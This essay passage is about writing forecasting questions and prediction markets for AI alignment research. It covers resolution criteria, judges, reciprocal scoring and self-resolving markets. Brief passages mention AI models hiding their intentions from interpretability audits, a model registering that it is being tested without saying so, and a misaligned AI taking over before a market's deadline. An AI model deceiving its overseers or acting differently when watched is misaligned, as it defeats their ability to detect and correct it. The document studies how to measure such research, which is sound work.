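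Yudkowsky's side would win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to fit in. As an example, Christiano suggested a year of 50% growth right after one of less than 10%. He found these terms unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and would then collect just before the end under somewhat arbitrary conditions. Removing the 2045 deadline would have made Christiano more confident of the growth, but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

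## Forecasting questions settled by an observable event

A forecasting question is open to anyone, so people who have never spoken to its author have to read the criteria the same way, whereas the terms of a bet only have to satisfy the two people making it. This openness also lets many people forecast the same event, so a grader can compare their scores directly.

### How to write one

1. Name an event that a stranger could recognise. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as a "restaurant" or as selling something "regularly", and an arbiter had to decide.
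2. Set a threshold, such as a score or a count. Nobody should have reached it yet, but forecasters should still disagree about whether anyone will.
3. Give an exact date, and say whether the event or its publication has to come first.
4. Name the source that will settle the question, and a second one in case the first disappears.
5. List the cases that void it. These should be events that prevent a fair test, such as the owner of a benchmark withdrawing it.
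6. Try the criteria on awkward scenarios. Look for ways the event could happen without the change you care about, and ways the change could happen without the event.

*Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a technical question can fail to capture what its author was unsure about.

A question's title also needs checking, because many forecasters will read little else. *Question Writing*, a guide from the large forecasting site Metaculus, recommends moving tedious details into the fine print but says the title must match the criteria. The site's moderators check that the title doesn't make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria do.

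### What a clean question leaves out

The easiest facts to check are often not the ones people care about most. Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question, and prefers to ask what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Anyone will be able to look up the score, but a country can lose a lot of points without collapsing.

Questions about interpretability have the same problem. In December 2022 Neel Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in the field. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved to the percentage of problems marked as having existing work in an online copy of the list. That figure rose from 6% when the market opened to 14%, or 28 problems, when it resolved. At one point traders had expected 23%. The question was easy to resolve, but "existing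 work" is a much weaker standard than "solved". The percentage could include problems with only an inconclusive paper and omit fully solved problems whose solutions nobody had added to the list.

Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* measures the field by one company's revenue from it in 2028. A company might earn a lot by explaining mortgage decisions to regulators without making any AI safer. Manifold's *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?* measures scientific progress more directly. It gives the example of researchers finding the part of a language model that sorts lists, reversing it, and showing that the model now sorts backwards. This would show real understanding, but only of one small part of the model.

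Vague questions can be harder to score. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* concerns a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The title implies a percentage answer, but under the description the problem counts as solved once researchers generally accept that they understand the majority of the model's computations. The market stood at 33%, which could mean that a third of the problem is solved or that it has a one-in-three chance of being solved.

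A question writer can specify every detail of how the question resolves in advance or, as *Systematizing Epistemics* describes, state principles and a procedure for deciding the details later. Specifying everything in advance takes more work and can still go wrong. A commenter on *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Harmful* said that Metaculus questions fairly often resolve against the answer most people think is right because of a technicality. The commenter also thought that many people wouldn't bother to write questions on Manifold if it required that much precision.

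### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". This is a goal rather than a forecast, and Amodei gave no probability of reaching it.

The essay contains both a forecast and a goal, which are easy to confuse. The forecast is that Amodei "would bet strongly" that within 5–10 years, on its current trajectory, interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. A grader would have to wait until 2035 to mark this wrong, and would have no stated probability to score. A defender could also already say that the "current trajectory" has changed, because the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since announced a change of aims.

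The goal is more urgent than the forecast because Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. But someone has to define nearly every word of the goal precisely before it can be used as a forecasting question.

"By 2027" could mean before 2027 starts or before it ends. In early December 2026, the first deadline is less than a month away and the second is more than a year away. Anthropic will almost certainly miss the first, because its published results are a long way from showing that its tools reliably detect most problems. The questions below use the end of 2027.

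"Most model problems" is harder, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems and so nobody knows how many "most" would be. One solution is to plant the problems. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A question could build on this:

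| Part | Question A, on planted problems |
|---|---|
| Event | Investigators using interpretability tools identify problems that another team planted in a model |
| Threshold | The team plants at least 20 problems, and for more than half of them, at least nine out of ten independent investigators name the problem |
| Date | Someone publishes the result before 1 January 2028 |
| Source | A paper or company report that lists every planted problem and every answer |
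| Void if | Investigators saw the answers beforehand, and nobody repeats the test in time |

Here, "most" means "more than half" and "reliably" means "nine out of ten". A test that counted only the total number of correct answers would confuse how many problems investigators can find with how reliably they find them. Investigators who found each problem 60% of the time would get the same total as investigators who always found the same 60% of the problems and never found the rest.

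Here are some awkward scenarios for this question:

- The investigators have the tools but find the flaws just by chatting with the model. The criteria should require a second group without the tools, which fails to reach the threshold.
- The investigators report so many suspicions that some are bound to be right. Each should have to name a single problem, and some of the models should have nothing planted in them.
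- Anthropic runs the test on a tiny research model. The criteria should name a model that the company was selling within the past year.
- AI agents do all the investigating. This should count, because the goal is about what interpretability can detect, whoever uses it.
- Nobody publishes a test. The question as written resolves NO, so a company can't escape a bad result by staying silent.

Even with these repairs, planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, or just different. Two other questions use real problems:

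| Question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| A. Will investigators reliably find most planted problems? | Problems that arise in ordinary training, which may look nothing like planted ones |
| B. For every flagship model released in 2027, will Anthropic report at least one problem that interpretability found and behavioural tests missed? (Void if it releases none) | How many problems both methods missed; a model with no problems would also count against the agenda |
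| C. Of the first 20 problems that outsiders document in the first such model, did Anthropic's interpretability report at release name more than half? (Void if outsiders document fewer than 20 within six months) | Problems that nobody notices, including successful deception |

The evidence from 2026 shows how much the choice matters. Question B looks achievable because one finding per model might be enough for a YES, such as the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested without stating this in its output. But a YES on those grounds would provide almost no evidence about whether interpretability detects *most* problems.

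Question A is much more demanding. AI agents using Anthropic's method for putting a model's activity into words beat the baselines on a similar task, but an agent can do that and still fail most of the time. The answer might also depend on which problems the team plants. A July 2026 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Investigators might do well if the planted problems show up in that small set and badly otherwise.

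Question C comes closest to the wording of the goal, but it can't account for the failure that worries people most, a model that hides its intentions from everyone. Outsiders would never document that failure, so interpretability could get a perfect score despite it. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disputes the argument that this research is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, an argument its author admits to having once believed. None of the three questions would settle that dispute, although a clear NO on Question A would help the sceptics.

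### Gao's market on fully interpreting a model

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, opened a Manifold market with a 2028 deadline. Gao said in *leogao's Shortform* that the market was about how likely researchers are to "get ambitious mechanistic interpretability to GPT-2 level". Ambitious mechanistic interpretability means fully understanding how a neural network works, instead of just finding useful signals inside it.

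A reader asked whether the market would resolve YES if a misaligned AI took over, became superintelligent, solved interpretability for itself and perhaps shared the answer with some captive humans. The reader expected almost any route to YES to rely heavily on AI, so the details mattered. Gao hadn't considered this, because an AI capable of taking over by 2028 seemed extremely unlikely, but gave these answers:

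| What happens | Gao's resolution |
|---|---|
| Researchers succeed, with AI assistants doing much of the work | YES |
| AI kills everyone before 2028 | N/A, or maybe NO |
| People align AI without interpretability, and only solve interpretability after AI has transformed the world | N/A |

The choice between N/A and NO changes what the market's price means. Let *s* be the probability that researchers succeed in time, and *t* the probability that AI takes over first. If a takeover resolves NO, the fair price is *s*. If it voids the market, the fair price is

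s / (1 − t)

If *s* is 9% and *t* is 10%, the two prices are 9% and 10%, so the clause makes little difference. If *t* is 50%, they are 9% and 18%. Two traders could therefore agree on the chance of success and disagree about the price, only because one thinks a takeover is more likely.

Gao voided the third case on the grounds that it doesn't bear on whether the agenda looks good today. This is debatable, because if people can align AI without interpretability, that is a reason to have spent the money on something else. Voiding the case would exclude this evidence from a market meant to judge a research direction.

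The market was meant to show Gao whether people believed that this was a good research direction. Another commenter objected that ambitious interpretability is worth doing even if nobody fully understands a model by 2028, which the commenter doubted would happen, because the ideas developed along the way would help. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rest on assumptions about how models organise their internal activity, and rigorous work on small systems could test those assumptions.

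Gao replied that prediction markets need a "bright red line somewhere" and suggested the commenter make a different market. The commenter didn't care about prediction markets, but worried that people who think full understanding is impossible often treat that belief as a reason not to try.

The objection is right, and Gao's writing supports it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao admits that full understanding might not be possible and defends the work as a big bet with a big payoff. If success were worth 100 units and had a 5% chance, the work's expected value would be 5 units, while a project with a 60% chance of producing 5 units would have an expected value of 3. Gao also hopes for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, GPT-2's smaller predecessor, because studying it would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. If researchers had achieved only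 the GPT-1-level model by 2028, the market should resolve NO even though the plan was working.

An agenda can also be likely to succeed and still have too many people working on it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda argued that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research but still needs people, a view that no single probability of success could express.

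The bright line needs a clearer definition. "GPT-2 level" might mean the original GPT-2 or a new model of similar ability designed to be easier to understand. Gao also concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition. One reader thought the goal was unattainable because AIs absorb so much of the world's detail, and asked why a project that settled for less should still be called ambitious.

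Gao suggests tests that a forecasting question could use. In one, researchers write explanations of when each feature in a model activates, replace the real activity with activity simulated from those explanations, and check whether the model performs as well as before. According to the essay, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind. "Will any method score above zero on [named test] by the end of 2028?" would be a question about an alignment agenda with a clear answer, though a yes would show only initial progress.

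### When the team dissolves

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The Manifold market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* set a deadline of the start of 2027. To count, the breakthrough had to matter roughly as much for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, did for deep learning. The market would also resolve NO if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised first.

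OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The market resolved NO on 17 May, more than two and a half years before the deadline.

This result is reasonable for anyone who wanted to know what the team would deliver. A funder deciding whether to back a group should care about the risk that it falls apart. But a reorganisation doesn't test a research idea. The company may have broken up the team because of money or a quarrel between managers, and the researchers can take the idea to another team or company.

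A clause that resolves a question as "no" if the research team dissolves can give the same score to forecasters with opposite views of the research. Suppose one forecaster thinks the team has a 20% chance of lasting and, if it lasts, a 50% chance of a breakthrough. Another gives it an 80% chance of lasting but only a 12.5% chance of a breakthrough if it does. Both should forecast a 10% chance of a breakthrough, and when the team dissolves both get a Brier score of 0.01. It would have been better to ask separately whether the team would last and whether it would make a breakthrough if it did. The first forecaster would then have scored 0.04 on the team's survival and the second 0.64, while the question about a breakthrough would have been void.

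A question about the idea itself would be whether anyone, on any team, had achieved the result. Interpretability research at OpenAI continued, for instance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Gao and others trained language models with the vast majority of connections set to zero. They could trace some of these models' behaviours to mechanisms simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, although the method is too expensive for training leading models.

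One of the market's examples of a breakthrough was a new architecture with significant advantages for alignment that wasn't much more capable. The sparse models arguably fit this description, though they probably fall well short of the Transformer standard. The market had closed eighteen months earlier, so nobody had to decide whether they counted.

The criteria would have caused trouble even if the team had survived. Another example of a breakthrough that would count was finding the circuit that does addition in GPT-3, showing how it develops in training, and editing it to produce specific errors. One trader thought this would be impressive but wouldn't be a breakthrough in solving alignment. Another would have bet YES based on the market's title alone, until they saw how high the Transformer standard was. The market's creator reserved the right to accept other breakthroughs on an "I know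 it when I see it" basis, and so promised not to bet.

### How two sets of questions turned out

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning, started a contest on four AI benchmarks. Forecasters had to predict the best published score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were the first results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
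| MATH (mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for mathematics and knowledge fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more about 5% of the time. But both benchmarks test language models, so a single surprise about language models could explain both misses.

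The prizes averaged only about $20 per person for each question, which might explain careless forecasts. However, Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, around $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The actual score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The 50.3% score on MATH came out on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the question would have resolved to an older, lower score, and the forecasters would have looked more accurate even though AI was just as capable. A grader can reduce this problem by also publishing how the question would have resolved a month earlier and a month later.

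The altered-images benchmark was the only one that tested a safety property, and the only one on which AI fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that abilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. However, the evidence for slow safety progress was a single benchmark, and its result was still within the forecast's 90% range. Slow progress on a benchmark can also mean that few people are working on it.

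Four years later, 421 people answered the AI Digest's questions about 2025. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were good on most benchmarks. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. They did worse on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. Some had thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. Forecasters also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion.

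Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and all three ratings rose. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three related questions are too few to judge anyone by. The fourth question, on persuasion, was void and went unscored because OpenAI removed that category from its framework, another case in which a company's reorganisation decided how a question resolved.

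Very few of these questions concern alignment. The AI Digest asked eleven questions about benchmarks, risk ratings, revenue and public opinion, and none about whether an alignment method would work. Steinhardt's contest had the question on altered images, three on other benchmarks and two on computing power. The imbalance exists partly because it is convenient to borrow a capability benchmark that already has a public scoreboard. *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* warns question writers that they have probably gone wrong if they produce "yet another operationalization of timelines".

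## Forecasting questions settled by a later judgement

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth looked on Manifold for forecasts that could guide day-to-day research, and found many questions about when AI would gain some ability but almost none about what to work on. Wentworth wanted to know, for instance, which recent interpretability papers would look correct and valuable in a year or two, and whether anyone else would prove a certain conjecture if Wentworth didn't.

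No event shows that a paper was valuable, so a forecast about its value is harder to settle than one about whether a proof exists, which anyone can check. Wentworth suggested letting a later judgement settle forecasts like this. A researcher would write down a question such as "How will I rank the importance of this agenda in three years?", promise to answer it then, and open a market on the answer. Forecasters would be predicting an opinion, and if they expected the researcher to think much more of an agenda in three years than today, the researcher could start reading about it now.

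Wentworth thought that there were too few relevant questions, and that making the answers accurate was less urgent. This seems right about the markets of the time. But when an opinion settles a question, the result depends heavily on whose opinion it is.

### Five agendas and one judge

A LessWrong user called tailcalled volunteered to be the judge. In October 2022 tailcalled opened markets on four agendas and announced them in *AI research program prediction markets*. Forecasters had to predict whether tailcalled would think, by 20 October 2026, that each agenda had achieved something important. tailcalled later added a fifth. These were the prices on Manifold in June 2026:

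| Agenda | Main idea | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief state geometry (added later) | Language models may hold their beliefs about hidden causes in a definite geometric form | 24% | 24 |
| Brain-like AGI | Researchers should prepare for an AI that learns and chooses goals roughly as a human brain does | 22% | 20 |
| Shard theory | A learner's values grow out of many small drives, each tied to certain situations | 14% | 22 |
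| Natural abstractions | Very different minds will converge on the same simple concepts | 13% | 31 |
| Infra-Bayesianism | An agent can reason well even when none of its hypotheses fits the world exactly | 10% | 22 |

The deadline has since passed, but no published verdict or reasoning has turned up, so nobody can score these prices yet.

In *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved*, tailcalled promised to decide whether there had been "any important good results" since the market opened. Unless the answer was obvious, tailcalled would probably consult respected researchers, such as Wentworth or Steven Byrnes. tailcalled also disclosed an initial view that the agenda seemed stuck and had produced no real news for about half a year.

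A trader asked what would happen if the work led researchers to change direction. tailcalled answered that pointing to a good new direction would count as an important achievement, but an unrelated change might not. The researcher could say whether the old work had prompted the new. This rule is sensible because it covers a case that many observable criteria would not handle well, but it also makes a "yes" easier to reach than the question's title suggests.

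Readers of the announcement disagreed about what "important" should mean. One wanted the result to be important to alignment rather than to science in general. Someone replied that a line of research able to produce generally important results was also more likely to help alignment, and that any indicator after only four years would be imperfect. If importance to science in general were enough, the question could resolve "yes" for an agenda that had produced good mathematics but done nothing for safety.

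When a reader asked how many important findings to expect, tailcalled went through the sub-directions of the original four agendas, guessed a probability for each and added them up, which gave 2.2. If the findings are independent and evenly spread, each agenda can expect 0.55 of them, and the chance that it gets at least one is

1 − e^(−0.55) ≈ 42%

So in 2022 tailcalled should have expected to answer "yes" for about 1.7 of the four agendas. By June 2026 the four prices added up to 0.59. Traders may have seen few important results in the meantime, or they may have expected tailcalled to judge more strictly than tailcalled had expected to, and we can't tell which from the prices.

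### Other people's verdicts

Jacob Pfau, then a PhD student working on AI safety, copied the format for a question about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows but its overseers can't see, such as tampering with a camera. In *Will Jacob Pfau think that the Eliciting Latent Knowledge research program has*, Pfau (2022) was more specific than tailcalled about what evidence would be enough. Beating current methods on a benchmark that Pfau was building very likely would not be, but showing that a refined version of an existing proposal solved the problem very likely would.

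Pfau would also answer "no" if solving the problem came to seem much less important than it had in 2022. This rule is useful to someone deciding what to work on, because solving an unimportant problem isn't worth years of effort. But it means that a "no" could follow either from research that failed or from research that solved a problem Pfau no longer cared about. Pfau's market fell from 66% in September 2024 to 31% in October 2025. It's unclear whether traders had become less confident that the research would succeed or that Pfau would still care about it. The market also had only 14 traders by then, so a few small bets could explain the fall.

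A market on Pfau's own opinion has already resolved. Pfau promised to resolve Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should* "yes" if he believed that the largest share of the AI safety field should focus on aligning AI that does AI research. The market stood at 52% in January 2025, shortly before he answered "no". He still thought the problem very important, but doubted that it could absorb as many researchers as interpretability could. He called the question very hard to resolve and said that "no" was only marginally closer to his view.

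A forecaster who had said 52% gets a Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, because Pfau's very close decision went the other way. Judges who are this unsure should publish their uncertainty with the verdict, so that readers don't mistake a close call for a clear failure.

A survey doesn't depend on one person's close calls. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) concerns the share of experts who will call the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. In November 2025, the median of 14 forecasts was 23.6%. If the true figure were 24%, even a perfectly run survey of 100 experts would often be off by four points or more by chance. A bigger problem is that experts' opinions affect who remains in the field to be surveyed. Suppose 24 of 100 experts think current techniques are sufficient, and half of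 those 24 move on to other work because they consider the job done. Even if nobody changes their mind, the survey will find 12 out of 88, or about 14%.

Companies can serve as judges too. Manifold's *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is* will resolve according to the first official statement in which Anthropic confidently describes the problem as easy, intermediate or essentially unsolvable. In April 2025 traders gave 56% to intermediate, 29% to no such statement before 2030, 11% to easy and 4% to unsolvable. A company that sells AI has an obvious reason not to announce that nobody can make advanced AI safe, so the 4% is weak evidence of how likely the problem is to be unsolvable.

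Upvotes can settle a forecast much sooner. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a 2025 experiment that used markets to choose projects for a research programme called MARS. The organisers said there was no single clear metric for judging research, so they averaged forecasts of several outcomes. One was whether a project would produce a LessWrong post within six months that got at least 50 upvotes within a month. This is easy to check and doesn't take four years, but a month is too short for the kind of hindsight Wentworth wanted, and a popular post can be wrong.

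*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and hosted on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, makes a more formal proposal. Many of its questions rely on a "resolution council", a panel that would be willing to research a question and give its best estimate when no other source could settle it. One example is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI between 2024 and 2040, a figure it probably won't publish. Another is the year by which at least 15% of new US patents will be for designs generated mainly by AI.

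The list also gives a case where a council would be little use, which is estimating how much extinction risk comes from the first training run some number of times larger than GPT-4's. Using a council here "defeats the point a bit", because it wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. The same objection applies to any later judgement made without much new evidence. Tailcalled could read four years of new papers before judging, so forecasters had more to predict than tailcalled's opinion. A panel that meets in 2030 to decide whether debate would control a superintelligence may have little more relevant evidence than people have now.

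### How judges go wrong

Four years is long enough for a judge's standards to drift. tailcalled was excited about natural abstractions at first but had already become more doubtful by the time the market opened. Hindsight bias can add to the drift. For the markets, tailcalled offered to rate past research results that readers put forward, which is a good safeguard. A judge could rate twenty old results on the opening day, then rate them again before giving the verdict, without looking at the first ratings. If the judge called eight of them important the first time and three the second, the standard has become stricter, and the judge can say so or return to the original one.

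The judge may also have something to gain. Pfau once held a small stake in the market on his own opinion, but sold it and promised not to trade there again. The creator of the market on Anthropic's statement promised not to bet at all, because the decision might be subjective. The creator of Manifold's *Details of SSI's research and technology will leak* feels free to bet because he will follow the verdict that the writer of the original prediction gives in Forbes. This removes the creator's conflict of interest, but the Forbes writer is still grading his own prediction.

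Conflicts of interest that come from reputation or friendship are harder to remove than those that come from owning shares. Wentworth started the natural abstractions agenda, and tailcalled named him as a possible adviser on whether it had succeeded. Leaving him out would be a mistake, since he presumably knows the results better than anyone. The judge can publish Wentworth's submission and get the recommendation on whether the agenda succeeded from people who don't work on it.

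A market's price can influence its judge. A judge who has watched the price sit at 13% for months may come to see "no" as the sensible answer, and one who resolves against the price will have to explain the decision to annoyed traders. Prices in small markets are also fairly easy to move. One commenter on the natural abstractions market complained that nobody seemed to respond to incentives, and was tempted to push the price to an extreme to see whether anyone was paying attention. Judges should therefore write their verdict and reasons before the last weeks of trading, ideally without having followed the price, and have somebody else keep the text until the market closes.

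Some judges will stop paying attention to alignment. tailcalled described following the field "on and off for years", which is not a commitment to keep following it. A question can name a deputy judge and the date the deputy takes over, and can specify that it will be voided if neither judge is available. A famous outsider named as the judge may never give a usable verdict. In the comments on Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky*, one trader suggested that the market could already resolve "no" if OpenAI's team was working on a different problem from the one Yudkowsky cared about. The creator said they would be very hesitant to do that, even with direct input from Yudkowsky.

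The last weakness is that forecasters can do well by studying the judge instead of the research. A trader on the natural abstractions market was willing to bet 15,000 in play money on "no" at 38%, or 50,000 at 50%, but first wanted to talk to the judge, tailcalled, about "their current feelings". This is sensible for a trader, but it means that a funder reading the price is partly learning about tailcalled rather than the research.

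How much that matters depends on the judge's error rates. Let *p* be the probability that the agenda really achieves something important, *h* the chance that the judge says "yes" if it does, and *f* the chance that the judge says "yes" if it doesn't. The fair price is then

price = h × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose *h*, the share of successful agendas that the judge approves, is 80% and the price is 13%. The implied chance of real success is about 11% if the judge wrongly approves 5% of failed agendas, but only about 4% if the judge wrongly approves 10% of them. When the price is low, much of it can come from the chance that the judge wrongly approves a failed agenda.

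The price of the natural abstractions market may show this. It was 27% in September 2024, with about 25 months to go. If that had reflected only the chance of a future result, with results arriving at a steady rate, the price would have fallen to about 5% by June 2026, but it was 13%. Traders may have thought that an important result had already arrived and been unsure whether tailcalled would agree. With 31 traders, the difference could also be noise.

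Drawing a panel of judges by lot at the deadline, from a list fixed at the start, makes learning any one judge's tastes much less useful to forecasters. A panel can also be more accurate than a single judge if its members make different errors. If each of seven judges independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. But if all seven learned about an agenda from the same enthusiastic review, the majority can be wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge.

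### Reciprocal scoring

When no judge will ever know more than the forecasters, one option is to have no judge. Astral Codex Ten's *Information Markets, Decision Markets, Attention Markets, Action Markets* considers this for markets that predict the decisions of one of Manifold's founders, who has to make each decision to resolve its market. If all the traders knew that he wouldn't, but weren't sure that the others knew it too, they might still treat whatever answer they thought everyone else would pick as the right one. Astral Codex Ten expects this would break down quickly.

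Reciprocal scoring makes such guessing the official rule. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed it for questions that nobody can resolve. For the question of how likely debate is to control a superintelligence, it would work like this:

1. An organiser divides forecasters at random into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Everyone on each team gives a probability.
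3. The organiser takes the median of each team, say 30% and 24%.
4. Each team earns more the closer its median is to the other team's. Here the gap is six points.

A later judgement can settle a forecasting question without anyone having to observe a superintelligence. Forecasters still have a reason to think hard, because their best guide to what a careful team of judges will conclude is the evidence those judges would look at. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if forecasters and judges each expect the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose.

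The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Karger and colleagues, as reported in Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). In the experiment, 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. One group was scored against what happened, a control group had no such reward for accuracy, and a third group earned more for predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters. The third group was almost as accurate as the group scored on outcomes, with no significant difference, and both were more accurate than the control group. The third group also spent as much time on each question and consulted as many sources as the group scored on outcomes.

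This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't test the method as designed. Participants predicted the answers of superforecasters, who were themselves rewarded based on real outcomes, rather than the answers of a group like their own. A participant who believed that superforecasters are usually right could treat predicting their answers as nearly the same task as predicting what would happen. Lehmann points out that this gave participants a stronger incentive to be accurate than they would have had with two similar teams.

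In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, and both teams thought some policies would do much more than others. The study showed that the method is practical, but it couldn't show that either team was right, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy.

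Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using knowledge that the other side lacks. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a simpler scheme that pays two people for giving a picture the same label. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species. An interpretability researcher who has seen an unpublished negative result is in the same position. The result makes their forecast more accurate, but the other team's median won't reflect it.

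Participants may also learn to agree on an answer unrelated to the truth. In an experiment on peer prediction, a related method that pays people according to how their reports compare with a partner's, players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. A control group paid a flat fee was more honest. The game was unusually easy to exploit, since it had few possible outcomes and many rounds, and being honest took no effort. Lehmann thinks collusion is probably harder between groups, but concludes after reviewing more than 25 such methods that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for science, policy or business.

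Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want top forecasters to predict each other's judgements about long-range catastrophes. The predictions would depend heavily on which forecasters were chosen. Someone paid to match the sceptics in the 2023 project on AI risk should answer about 0.12%, and someone paid to match the concerned group should answer about 20%, whatever they privately believe. Mixing the two camps at random would give both teams a similar median, but that median would depend on how many people the organiser invited from each camp.

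### Self-resolving markets

A market can also use its own final forecast in place of an outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with what they know themselves, and gives a probability.
2. After every forecast there is a fixed chance, say 5%, that the market ends. On average it would then collect 20 forecasts.
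3. The last forecast becomes the reference.
4. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else gets paid for how much closer they moved the market to the reference.

The payment is a difference between two log scores, with the reference *r* standing in for the outcome. If the previous forecast was *a* and yours is *b*, you earn

r × log₂(b / a) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − b) / (1 − a))

Suppose you moved the market from 30% to 50%. You gain about 0.25 bits if it ends at 60% and lose about 0.24 bits if it ends at 20%.

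The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so should know more than anyone before them. This makes the final forecast a reasonable substitute for the truth, but it also means someone could give a misleading forecast to pull the final one towards it. The flat fee removes most of this incentive. Anyone paid by the formula has several people after them, whose independent information dilutes a false report. Because the ending is random, nobody knows whether they are one of the last few. With a 5% chance of ending after each forecast and a flat fee for the last five people, each forecaster has about a 77% chance of being paid by the formula.

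Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest. Their design also avoids a weakness of peer prediction, because forecasters who all repeat the same number never improve on the previous forecast and so earn nothing. These results come from mathematics, not from a trial with real people. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, that they start from the same beliefs, and that their separate pieces of evidence are connected only through the truth.

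### When everyone makes the same mistake

That last assumption fits alignment researchers poorly, because they read the same papers and talk to each other. Suppose a market on an agenda starts at 50%, and ten forecasters in turn each bring evidence that doubles the odds of success. The odds rise to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If all ten were relying on the same paper, the odds should have doubled only once, to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the paper was wrong, they shouldn't have risen at all. An ordinary market would eventually penalise all the forecasters for this. A self-resolving market pays the early ones for moving towards 99.9%, because it ended there.

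Reciprocal scoring has the same blind spot. Write each team's median as the true probability, plus an error *b* that both teams share, plus an error of its own. When an organiser subtracts one median from the other, the truth and *b* both cancel:

(truth + b + e₁) − (truth + b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

Two teams that are both 30 points too optimistic can therefore get a perfect score. A member who notices the mistake has no reason to correct it unless the other team is likely to notice it too.

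Detecting an error that forecasters share requires checking forecasts against real outcomes, but perhaps only a few of them. Lehmann notes that honest forecasting is still the best strategy when there is only a chance that anyone will check the answer, as with conditional forecasts. A funder could collect forecasts on whether each of 40 published claims about interpretability would replicate, pick four at random, and pay for those experiments. Each forecast would have a 10% chance of being scored, so the funder would need to make the rewards ten times larger to keep the same incentive. Forecasters who had all trusted the same bad paper would all risk losing money.

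This would answer part of Wentworth's question about which recent papers will turn out to be correct, but a judge would still have to decide which were valuable. It can't help with forecasts that an agenda will be enough for superhuman AI, because the funder has no experiment to test this that could go in the draw.
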